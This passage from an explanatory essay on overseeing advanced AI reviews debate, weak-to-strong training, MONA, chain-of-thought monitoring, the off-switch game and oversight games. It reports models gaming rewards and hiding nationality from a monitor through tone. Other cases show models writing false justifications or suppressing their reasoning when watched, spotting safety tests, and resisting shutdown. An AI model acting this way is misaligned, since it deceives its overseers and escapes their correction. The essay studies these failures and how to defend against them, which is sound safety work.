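Later work mostly supports the cautious reading. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that, in image recognition, the share recovered fell steadily as the gap in ability widened. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traced the main limits to the quality of the supervisor and to what the training rewards, and proved results that favour stopping before the student fits the weak labels too closely. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) offers a mathematical account in which the student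 improves by drawing on concepts it had before the weak training. That would explain why the method can work, but also means it depends on the student already having the right concept.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reached a related conclusion about reinforcement learning with few problems, unreliable rewards or substitute rewards. Models did well if their reasoning already supported their answers before this training, while others quickly memorised the training problems. A small Llama model failed under all three conditions, but succeeded when the researchers first trained it further on text from the subject and on worked reasoning. A system with no human data would have to acquire sound reasoning some other way before weak supervision could be expected to work.

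### How success falls as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how much the gap in ability matters. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent that is trying to escape oversight. They rated each model's general ability with Elo scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They also gave each model separate Elo ratings for its two roles in each game. The overseer's chance of winning is

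1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

An overseer whose rating in the game is 400 points lower would therefore win about 9% of the time. A gap of 400 points in general ability can translate into a larger or smaller gap in a particular game, so Engels and colleagues fitted a line for each role. They used these lines to estimate the overseer's chances against an opponent 400 points stronger in general ability:

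| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | With four other villagers, identify the one player who is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right, without seeing the source text | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious code hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

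Debate's lead over the others is smaller than it looks, because a judge who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time. The more useful finding about debate is that judges did better as their general ability rose, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the attackers more than the overseers. Stronger attackers were more likely to write code that worked, but they were no better at hiding malicious code.

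The estimates already assume that developers split oversight into the number of stages most likely to succeed. A trusted model might supervise one that is 100 points stronger, which would then supervise another, until the chain covered all 400 points. Smaller steps are easier, but every one has to succeed, so four steps with a 90% chance each would have a 66% chance overall. If developers had to repeat the process for each new generation of models, with a 10% chance each time of permanently losing control, they would have less than a 50% chance of still being in control after seven generations.

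Engels and colleagues told the models to behave deceptively, and the games are much simpler than overseeing real research. The wargame, for example, measures whether a model can tell a convincing story about escaping. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts for real systems. The general trend is more believable, as oversight generally succeeded less often against stronger opponents, though the size of the advantage depended heavily on the task.

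### Debates in front of people

The judges in those games were language models. Several experiments have also used human judges, and have compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer it was assigned. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three of them, from 2023 and 2024. When the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate. When the consultants were people, judges often went wrong because the consultant withheld the important evidence, which an opponent would have had a strong reason to bring up.

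*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five newer experiments with 507 people in all. The debates concerned ten scientific and technological discoveries that take expertise to assess, and the researchers designed them so that neither the people nor the AI judges would already know the answers. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, and judgements they were very confident in after a debate were more often right. The researchers report that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy was 50.6% before and 58.4% after, but their statistical test did not support that difference.

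Weaker language models gained much less as judges. Debate helped them significantly in some settings and made them less accurate in others. This is a problem for training because people can judge only a small fraction of the debates it requires, and Irving and colleagues had planned to train a model to judge the rest.

Even in the human result, people were wrong more than 40% of the time, and a debater would learn to exploit any errors that most judges share. The result is also only partly consistent with the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, in which reading a model's arguments for both answers helped people catch its mistakes but did not make them more accurate overall. Their participants read two prepared arguments, and neither side could respond to the other.

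*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) comes closer to how developers would use debate. It compares the rewards that a weaker judge gives a stronger model's answers after a debate, after a consultancy and after seeing the answer alone, and the results favour debate. Developers would still have to train a model on those rewards, and the model may find the cases where the judge remains wrong. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a survey from September 2026, concluded that the evidence for debate was still mainly theoretical and that it was too early to rank the methods for agents in commercial use.

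### What laboratories use

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) states that there was no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such protocols in production. Laboratories may use methods that they don't publish. The statement also depends on what counts as a protocol, because developers have trained models on feedback from other models for years. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, for example, a model judges answers against written principles. This saves human effort, but no opponent looks for the judge's mistakes and no theorem establishes when the judge will be right.

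AI systems already check one another's work informally. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who said that staff now have little choice but to ask one copy of a model to read what another has written, although people were still reading the code themselves a model generation or so earlier. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of such work to overwhelm human reviewers long before any of it becomes too difficult for an expert to understand.

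## Keeping the system's plans and reasoning within human understanding

Debate and weak-to-strong generalisation are ways for people to supervise a system that has surpassed them. Another reply to the sixth premise is to restrict the system to methods that people understand, even when stranger ones would work better.

How much developers lose by keeping a system understandable depends on whether they give up superhuman results, superhuman plans or non-human reasoning. A result is superhuman if no person could have achieved it. A plan is superhuman if people can't see its point until it has worked, as with AlphaGo's 37th move. Reasoning is non-human if people can't read it, like the thousands of numbers inside AlphaZero's network. These can occur separately. A calculator gets superhuman results with arithmetic that anyone could follow, and if Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, Lean could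 check the proof however Claude had found it.

The main proposals all allow superhuman results. A training method called MONA excludes superhuman plans, monitoring a model's written reasoning depends on excluding non-human reasoning, and simulating people excludes both superhuman plans and non-human reasoning.

### Approval in place of consequences

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) introduces Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a method developed at Google DeepMind to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets an undeserved reward through two or more actions, none of which would earn it alone. People find such hacks hard to spot because each action can look harmless.

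In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose the action with the highest

reward now + expected later rewards

With MONA, it learns to choose the action with the highest

reward now + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate, made without seeing the outcome, of how useful an action will be later. The agent can still carry out long plans if the overseer sees the point of each step. Silver and Sutton object to judging actions in advance because it stops an agent from finding strategies that people undervalue. Farquhar and colleagues accept that loss because people often can't tell whether a strategy they don't understand is brilliant or harmful.

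Suppose the health assistant gives advice once a week and its reward comes from a user's step counter. In the first week it can recommend daily walks, an app, or a set of odd balance exercises. The walks would help at once. The app would do nothing by itself, but the next week it would let the assistant make the counter treat typing as walking. The exercises would soon let the user walk much further, though no doctor would understand why.

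| First week's advice | Reward now | Later rewards | Approval | Total in ordinary RL | Total with MONA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daily walks | 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Install the app | 0 | 12 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Balance exercises | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

MONA chooses the walks over the app that ordinary reinforcement learning would choose. This only requires the overseer to see no great use for the app, even if they don't suspect it. But MONA also passes over the balance exercises, which would have been better for the user than walking. If a physiotherapist came to understand the exercises and raised the approval score for them to 7, MONA would choose them. Teaching people what a system knows, as researchers did with AlphaZero and the grandmasters, would therefore widen the range of plans MONA allows.

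MONA does not protect against a single action that fools the overseer. If the assistant wrote a false but persuasive case for the app and the app's approval rose to 6, MONA would favour it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained with MONA has no incentive to control later situations or rewards, but they note that it still has an incentive to win approval by misleading people.

### Three tests of MONA

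Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, with the same rewards for both. In the first, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were correct, even if they covered only easy cases. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very simple tests and code that passed them without solving the whole problem. With MONA, it earned less reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

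The second task was to decide on loan applications without considering nationality. The model first rewrote each application to remove the applicant's nationality, then made its decision from the rewritten text alone. In the researchers' invented data, cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. Another copy of the model acted as a monitor and penalised any mention of nationality.

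The model trained in the ordinary way rarely triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. For a Welsh teacher, whom the data marked for acceptance, it described expenses that nearly equalled her income as a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that the same figures left very little disposable income. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

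In the third task, a simple agent moved around a grid and had to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box, then scored by pushing both into the hole. MONA agents did not cheat this way. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents had to plan further ahead to do the task at all, but even with large errors, they could do it well without cheating at some planning distance.

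Approval based on what an action leads to can bring cheating back. The researchers tried to improve approval of the loan summaries by letting a fixed copy of the model make each decision and using the outcome as approval. The cheating returned because the model learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the copy. Asking better forecasters can cause a similar problem. Traders in a prediction market might notice the coded nationality and correctly forecast a high reward, without mentioning that the reward was undeserved.

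These experiments show that MONA can work even when nobody detects the cheating, which is an advantage over repairing rewards one at a time. But two of the tasks had only two steps, and the third was a toy problem. Overseers also have to keep each step small enough to judge, and a very capable system might do serious harm in one step.

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes points out that Silver and Sutton welcome effective strategies that people don't understand, while Silver's former colleagues at DeepMind wanted to prevent them with MONA. He thinks both groups are right, since such strategies make a system more capable and less safe. He considers MONA too limiting, and thinks general intelligence probably requires long-term goals.

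Farquhar and colleagues partly agree. They write that MONA would make a move like move 37 difficult or impossible to learn, but argue that a system trained with it could still exceed human performance, because people can recognise good plans that they couldn't have made. They advised against using MONA on the systems of January 2025, which they thought posed limited risks. That advice looks dated after the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents made the kind of long preparation that MONA does not reward.

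### Reading a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argued that people can monitor this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warned that some misbehaviour would escape notice and that the opportunity might not last. Monitoring works best on problems too hard for the model to solve without writing out its working.

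Silver and Sutton think human language is very unlikely to be the best medium for thought, and expect AI systems to discover more efficient ones. They have a point, since a word from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits of information, whereas a network passes thousands of numbers from each layer to the next. Galetti (2026), in *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*, describes a design that feeds an intermediate result back through the network several times before the model writes a word. He says OpenAI appears to use this design in its Astra models, and that many experts fear it makes a model's reasoning much harder to see.

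Even fluent reasoning can leave out what determined the answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment from April 2025 in which Anthropic gave models hints about test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for following wrong hints, and they often wrote false justifications for those answers.

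The hint figures may overstate the problem. In July 2026, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can shape a model's written steps even when the model doesn't mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. A monitor that checks the written steps to find out why a model chose an answer would still miss the hint.

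A separate danger is that models may learn to control the reasoning they write. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, reported that models did this badly and described that as reassuring. Models have since become much better at it. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions to alter its reasoning in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%, for reasoning of moderate length. Astra sometimes wrote much less reasoning when OpenAI told it that someone was monitoring it. In some successful simulated attacks, it wrote no reasoning at all.

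OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better initial training and some design changes help models solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase models' control over the reasoning they do write. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect signs of how well people can monitor a model, but expects monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent.

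The evidence shows that a safeguard is weakening, but it does not prove that models use this control to deceive or that their behaviour is getting worse. Inc. Russia, summarising the same research, notes that in some tests the models with more control were no better at evading monitors. Astra also produced about half as many serious warnings of misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks.

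A monitor can also become less accurate when it reads more of a model's reasoning. In a simulation by AISI, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's actions and missed 19% of those that contained violations. When it could also read the full reasoning, it missed 51%. Exame reports that OpenAI did not explain the drop in accuracy or disclose the number of records. AISI warns that related models may share blind spots. The monitor may also have accepted excuses in the reasoning, much as Wen's raters did. Other researchers have found cases where the reasoning revealed problems that the actions alone did not.

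### Whether developers can keep reasoning readable

Developers' own training can make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. In the loan experiment, combining a monitor's penalty with a reward for good decisions left the model with a way to use nationality unnoticed. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using weak antibiotics, because the misbehaviour that survives is the kind the monitor can't detect. The comparison doesn't fit their own result perfectly. In one run they accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still encoded nationality in its tone, probably because it already tended not to mention nationality before training.

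*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies flawed rewards as another reason a model's reasoning can become harder to monitor. It also cites research on models whose graders were accidentally given access to their reasoning. Developers can avoid that mistake by hiding the reasoning from whatever calculates the reward. However, training on the answer can still change the reasoning, because the same network writes both.

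Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose adding a stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. Their measure is mutual information, which is how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output:

information = uncertainty before reading − uncertainty after reading

Suppose half of a model's answers are safe and half are unsafe. A reader who has seen only the question has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the answer will be safe. If reading the model's reasoning lets the reader predict this correctly 90% of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reasoning provided 0.53 bits of information. Reasoning that looked the same whichever answer followed would provide none.

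The training needs no monitor, so it gives the model no particular monitor to evade. The researchers tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less useful, one of them because it had been trained against a monitor. Monitoring improved in all three. However, a private code can also be informative. Anyone who knew the code could have predicted the model's decision from the tone of the loan summaries.

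*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) also raises the possibility that developers have not tried hard enough to make reasoning legible. Companies train models to reason briefly because it saves money, and the condensed reasoning of models such as GPT-OSS-120B is less helpful to weaker models. Rewarding clarity along with correctness might change that. Another option, which Inc. Russia describes based on earlier OpenAI research, is to use a smaller model that reasons at length. Such a model can sometimes match a larger one that reasons briefly, and people can monitor it more easily, but it needs more computing power.

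### Simulating people

In *A human simulator is a minimal example of a capable, aligned AI*, Caleb Biddulph (2026), who also worked on MONA, goes further and suggests building systems that do what a particular person would do, as closely as possible. A language model that has only learned to predict text already imitates people roughly, and he thinks a little more training could make it imitate one person reliably. He builds on *Guardian Angels*, in which Gwern (2025) proposed personal models that emulate their users' values and preferences to amplify the users instead of replacing them.

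Biddulph argues that a faithful simulation would be aligned with the person it simulates almost by definition. Its plans and reasoning would also be human, though its results might be superhuman. A thousand copies of an engineer, each working 20 times as fast as she does, would do 20,000 years of her work in a year. *turing test passing ai implies aligned ai* similarly proposes getting superhuman results from large organisations of simulated people. It counts a simulation as faithful only if no combination of people and machines, even with a vast amount of computing, could tell its output from the person's.

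The simulated engineers would probably not play the 37th move if no person would have thought of it. They would also have to work through mathematics as people do, without superhuman intuition. Biddulph accepts that a simulator might not be as capable as an AI system could be, but thinks it would be capable enough to transform society.

He also warns that powerful simulators could be very harmful and destabilising. People are not always safe, and *A “Bitter Lesson” Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* says that AI systems with human-like values would understand morality as well as people do but might abandon it under pressure. It expects police and other ordinary safeguards to work against these systems while their abilities remain close to human. Police might be unable to stop a thousand copies of a dishonest person running at high speed, and nobody knows how an honest person would behave after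 centuries of simulated work alongside copies of herself.

The proposal depends on the simulation being faithful, which Biddulph assumes for the sake of argument. A model could match someone's behaviour in every test and still differ in rare situations, like the health assistants that gave the same advice despite having different aims. Further reinforcement learning could also make the simulator more capable and less like the person. Biddulph therefore considers a world in which all the most capable systems are pure simulators. Language models already inherit dispositions from human text, which makes them a useful starting point for such a simulation. Ineffable Intelligence's superlearner could not use the approach, because a system can't imitate people without data about them.

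### Testing whether researchers still understand their work

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which hold people to a standard, whereas MONA, readable reasoning and simulation limit the system. Independent experts choose an important piece of AI research, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and ask the staff responsible to explain it. The staff can use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions. Different people can answer different questions, since nobody is expected to know the whole project, but together they must show a thorough understanding of the work's design, code and development, and good familiarity with the results.

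If the staff failed, the company would have to pause releases that depend on the work until they understood it. After repeated failures, the unit's authority to release anything would be suspended. Staff would get little notice, and only what they understood when they approved the work would count.

The need to keep AI systems' plans and reasoning understandable to people is plausible. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he could "barely look at raw code anymore". Bodkin and colleagues found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. In experiments by other researchers, programmers who used AI to learn a new software library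 understood it less well than those who learned without AI, and were not significantly faster on average.

Auditors wouldn't need to examine everything. If staff would fail audits on a quarter of their work, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on 5% of it, reaching the same chance would take 90 audits. Sampling is a good way to find out that a company has widely lost track of its work, but a poor way to find a single piece of sabotage, since auditing 17 of 5,000 pieces of work at random would have about a 0.3% chance of including it.

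Staff would also not have to explain a model's behavior beyond what the industry generally understands. Bodkin and colleagues could hardly require more, because nobody can yet give fuller explanations reliably. A team could therefore pass if it fully understood how it had trained a model but didn't know what goals the model had learned.

### Whether competitors would overtake the cautious

Developers who accept any of these limits may lose to developers who don't. *Being Against Handoverism*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes an OpenAI researcher known as roon, who wrote that embracing advanced AI had been the best predictor of success for decades, and that organisations end up "giving more of oneself to it" whatever their original goals. The essay also discusses Boaz Barak's proposal to keep AI under human control using monitoring and aligned AI systems. The proposal would require a cap on the rate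 of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set one.

The China version of the objection may be weaker than it sounds. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American progress. If American companies held back each new model for six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing or automated research would use up part of the lead, but probably not all of it. This argument about slower progress and later releases less clearly applies to a permanent ban on certain plans, which a Chinese company could ignore even if it had copied everything else.

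It also doesn't help one American company compete with another. A common rule would be more useful to these companies than a voluntary limit. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that advances in AI should not reduce people's ability to scrutinise it. A law requiring this could impose the same costs on every company it covered.

These methods have very different drawbacks. Audits take staff time, and longer readable reasoning takes computing. Simulating people gives up any ability that no person has. How much MONA gives up depends on the task. In formal mathematics, MONA could rule out strange and brilliant proofs, but people have little need to understand the plan in advance there because Lean can check the result. In planning a forty-year pension reform, MONA would give up very little, because a system that can't observe the outcome couldn't learn a brilliant plan from it anyway.

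The competitive pressure is greatest in work such as running a business, where results are easy to measure and easy to fake. An agent trained on profit might find both better products and better ways to hide fraud. MONA would keep it from finding some of each, and at first the company's accounts would show only that it earned less than its rivals.

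## Whether a wrongly aimed system can be noticed and corrected in time

Developers who reject limits like these can let a system act, watch what happens and repair what goes wrong. Silver and Sutton favour this reply to the sixth premise, and propose that people adjust a system's rewards when its behaviour starts to harm people. They add that the time physical experiments take may slow progress. An AI system that designs drugs would have to wait for each trial to end, and its overseers would see the result as soon as the system received it.

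For this to work, somebody has to notice the fault before the harm is permanent, and the system has to let them fix it.

### The cycle of training, observing and fixing

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes calls the cycle of training an agent, watching it and fixing its faults "the usual agent debugging loop". For example, developers could fix the Coast Runners boat, which spun in circles scoring points from green blocks, by rewarding it for passing waypoints along the course or by deleting the blocks.

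Byrnes thinks this cycle explains how researchers have achieved so much with reinforcement learning even though reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation remain unsolved. He expects the cycle to fail once an agent can plan around its developers' intervention, much as someone packs a lunch because the cafeteria may be closed. Such an agent would keep its developers from noticing a problem while it gathered resources and copied itself to computers they didn't control.

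A badly aimed agent that cannot yet plan this well behaves badly and gets repaired, but one that can will behave well until nobody can stop it. Byrnes therefore expects a sharp change. If he is right, a long record of successful repairs is weak evidence that the next repair will work on an agent that plans better. The record would still be useful if agents got better at planning gradually, because their first attempts to hide things would probably be clumsy. People noticed a warning of this kind when Claude Mythos wrote that a perfect score would look suspicious.

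Slow experiments give people less time than Silver and Sutton's argument suggests. They slow a system's learning about medicine, but an agent can copy itself to another computer or break into a network without a laboratory. The Hugging Face incident lasted days.

### The off-switch game

Byrnes assumes that the agent treats correction as an obstacle. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked whether designers could give a system a reason to allow correction. An agent with a fixed goal usually has a reason to resist being switched off, even without a survival instinct, because it can't reach the goal once it is off.

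Their game has a robot and a person. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the person, but it is unsure what U is. It has three options:

- act at once, which yields U
- switch itself off, which yields 0
- propose the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off

The robot's aim is to get the best result for the person. If the person knows U and always decides correctly, waiting yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. This gives

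E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over everything the robot thinks possible. The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the best that the robot can do on its own. Waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the health assistant is considering a fasting plan for a user. The plan is worth +10 if her heart is healthy and −20 if it isn't, and the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that it is healthy. Starting the plan without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and dropping it is worth 0. If her doctor knows the state of her heart, deferring to the doctor is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because the doctor will stop the plan whenever it would hurt her.

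The assistant benefits from deferring to the doctor because the doctor's decision depends on whether the plan is good. Lightning could also switch the assistant off, but it would do so whether the plan was good or bad, so the assistant would gain nothing by staying exposed to it.

### When the person makes mistakes

Real doctors are sometimes wrong. Suppose this one allows 30% of the bad plans and stops 30% of the good ones.

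| Assistant's confidence that the plan is good | Act without asking | Defer to a doctor who is always right | Defer to a doctor who errs 30% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 1.8 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 6.35 |

At 60% confidence, the assistant should still defer. At 95%, it does better by acting alone, because the doctor is more likely to block a good plan than to catch a bad one. The threshold is about 82%, and it would be about 97% if the doctor erred only 5% of the time.

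The incentive to defer therefore weakens as a system comes to know more than its overseer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

incentive to defer = σ² × (the person's responsiveness to U) − |μ| × (the chance that the person overrules the robot)

Responsiveness is how quickly the person becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises. A system that learns from experience keeps reducing its uncertainty, σ², which shrinks the first term, while a person who makes mistakes will still sometimes overrule the system.

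Within the game, this isn't a fault, because the user gains more from a well-informed assistant that acts alone (8.5) than from one that defers to a poor doctor (6.35). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off switch. But adults may one day be in the toddler's position relative to a superhuman system, and the game gives such a system no reason to treat them differently.

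*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the result to cases where the person and the AI system each see only part of the situation. A rational system always defers to a person who is better informed and never to one who is less informed, even though it aims to serve the person's interests. In the study, showing the person more or the system less can make the system less willing to defer. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models a similar difficulty over repeated decisions, where only the person knows what she wants and only the AI system knows how good its proposals are.

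### Whether the system's estimate is right

All these results concern what a system should do given its own estimate of U. Suppose the assistant is 95% confident that each of its fasting plans is good, but only 60% are. By its estimate, acting is worth 8.5 and asking 6.35, so it acts. Its users lose 2 on average, whereas asking would have gained them 1.8. A doctor watching sees the assistant go ahead without asking, just as it would if its confidence were justified.

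More experience does not necessarily correct a wrong aim. If an assistant has learned to treat low heart-rate readings as what users want, each month of data makes it better at predicting the readings and more confident in the wrong goal.

Designers could try to keep the system unsure of what people want, but too much uncertainty makes it ineffective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduces this value more when the robot has more actions to choose from. Developers who compete on results will therefore be tempted to err towards confidence, and an overconfident system is hard to correct.

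The game also leaves out other sources of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with such a source might disable its off switch, learn U, and only then decide what to do. The health assistant, for example, could read the user's medical records instead of waiting for her doctor.

The most serious gap is that the robot already aims at what is best for the person and is unsure only what that is. The fifth premise is that training may produce a system that aims at something else. Such a system could be just as uncertain without being any safer. For instance, an assistant that aims at a high score may be unsure what its grader likes, which would give it a reason to consult the grader but not the doctor.

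Another way to get deference doesn't depend on uncertainty. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that AI systems with settled goals will tend to treat human override as something to avoid. It also presents Christiano's counter-argument that training may produce stable corrigibility if it rewards deference and penalises attempts to avoid shutdown. The conjecture would then hold only where corrigibility failed to carry over to new situations. The counter-argument is plausible, since training can strengthen other kinds of good behaviour, but it relies on the training generalising well.

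### When to ask and when to act

People can't check every action a system takes, even if it lets them. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, studied how a person and an AI system could learn to save oversight for the moments that need it. At each step, the system chooses whether to act or ask, and at the same time the person chooses whether to trust or oversee. The person can change the action only if they are overseeing and the system asks, so they can't stop the system if it acts without asking.

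Their first theorem is that if the system gains by acting instead of asking in some situation, the person does not lose. This holds under two conditions. When either side changes its behaviour, its own gain or loss must equal the change in a single quantity that both sides share. The person must also get no separate benefit from being asked more often. Giving both sides the same reward satisfies both conditions, but the theorem is then almost trivial, because whatever is good for one is good for the other.

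The other theorems use a shared reward that subtracts points for unsafe actions, for asking and for overseeing. If the two sides can work together with complete safety, then one safe way of doing so uses the least oversight, and neither side can improve on it alone without giving up safety. The system also loses only a limited amount of performance, as long as each correction reduces performance only slightly.

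Overman and Bayati also worked out what happens if each side has a small private interest as well. If this is worth at most κ per step, and γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before, then the person can lose at most

4κ / (1 − γ)

when the system chooses to act because it gains by it. With γ at 0.99, a private interest of 0.01 per step limits the loss to 4 points. A private interest of 0.1 allows a loss of 40.

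In the first experiment, researchers trained an agent to cross a grid, froze what it had learned, and then put lava in three places along its route. The penalty was 50 points for stepping into lava and 0.1 points each for asking and overseeing. The simulated person knew which moves led into lava but not where the agent was going, and corrected it by picking a safe move at random. The agent and the simulated person learned to cooperate, with the agent asking and the person overseeing on about 28% of steps, and the agent reached its goal without touching the lava.

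In the second experiment, two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model played the system and the person in simulated office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. After training, the system consulted the person at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones.

The lava result is encouraging because the overseer was much less capable than the agent and still corrected it. But the overseer could always recognise lava, which people can't always do with dangers such as bad medical advice. In the second experiment, the "person" was a model trained on the same reward as the system. Overman and Bayati designed the game for cases where people lose control by accident, through too much trust or too many decisions, so it offers little protection from an agent that works against them.

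### Keeping harm below a chosen rate

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, drop the assumption that the system shares people's interests. In their method, several weaker overseers score each action that the system proposes, and also score a safe default such as doing nothing. The penalty Δ is the total difference between the two sets of scores. The method then picks the action with the highest

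U − λΔ

where U is now the system's own rating of the action and λ sets how cautious the method is. After each action, somebody observes the harm, ℓ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the method updates its caution:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

α is the rate of harm the developers will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 5% and η at 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel one harmful action, so over time about 1 action in 20 can do harm.

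Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm settles at or below α, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof requires the default to be completely safe, the overseers to score every other action differently from it, and somebody to observe the harm after each action. If the harm takes up to D steps to show, the average still settles at or below α, but more slowly, because the bound on the average after t steps rises by about D/t. For a health assistant that makes one decision a day and waits 90 days for each result, the average harm over the first year could exceed the target by an extra 25 percentage points.

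Researchers tested the method on 300 real software problems. A Claude model wrote three patches for each problem, and in about half the cases it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of a weaker Claude model reviewed each patch, and each copy saw only four other files from the project.

| How the patch was chosen | Chosen patches with a hidden flaw | Problems solved |
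| --- | --- | --- |
| Always the most basic patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Method with a 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Method with a 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but it gave up most of the benefit of the stronger patches. It also received feedback after every choice on whether the patch was flawed, which was possible because the researchers had planted the flaws. A company that could identify flaws this reliably would need the overseers much less. Overman and Bayati say that the method suits long-run rates of harm better than extremely rare catastrophes. If an agent escapes on its first harmful action, nobody can raise λ afterward.

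### Whether developers would notice the fault

Developers hope to use tests to find dangerous aims before a system can do much harm, but this becomes harder if the system recognises the tests. *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by an OpenAI researcher, argues that models are becoming so aware of their circumstances that people are losing the ability to see how models behave when they think nobody is watching. Developers can build "honeypots", which are fake opportunities to misbehave, but the researcher expects models to recognise these as tests and behave well.

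Passing a safety test is much weaker evidence that a model is safe if a dangerous model can usually recognise the test. Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous aim. A safe model always passes their test, and a dangerous one passes 30% of the time when it doesn't realise it is being tested. If a dangerous model never realises this, a pass lowers the chance of a dangerous aim to 7%. But if it recognises the test nine times out of ten and always behaves well when it does, a pass lowers the chance only to 19%.

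The researcher goes too far in concluding that future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about how models would behave without human control. A failed test would still be informative, and so would records of ordinary use in which a model had no reason to suspect a test. But the argument does mean that developers should not treat more passed tests as stronger evidence of safety.

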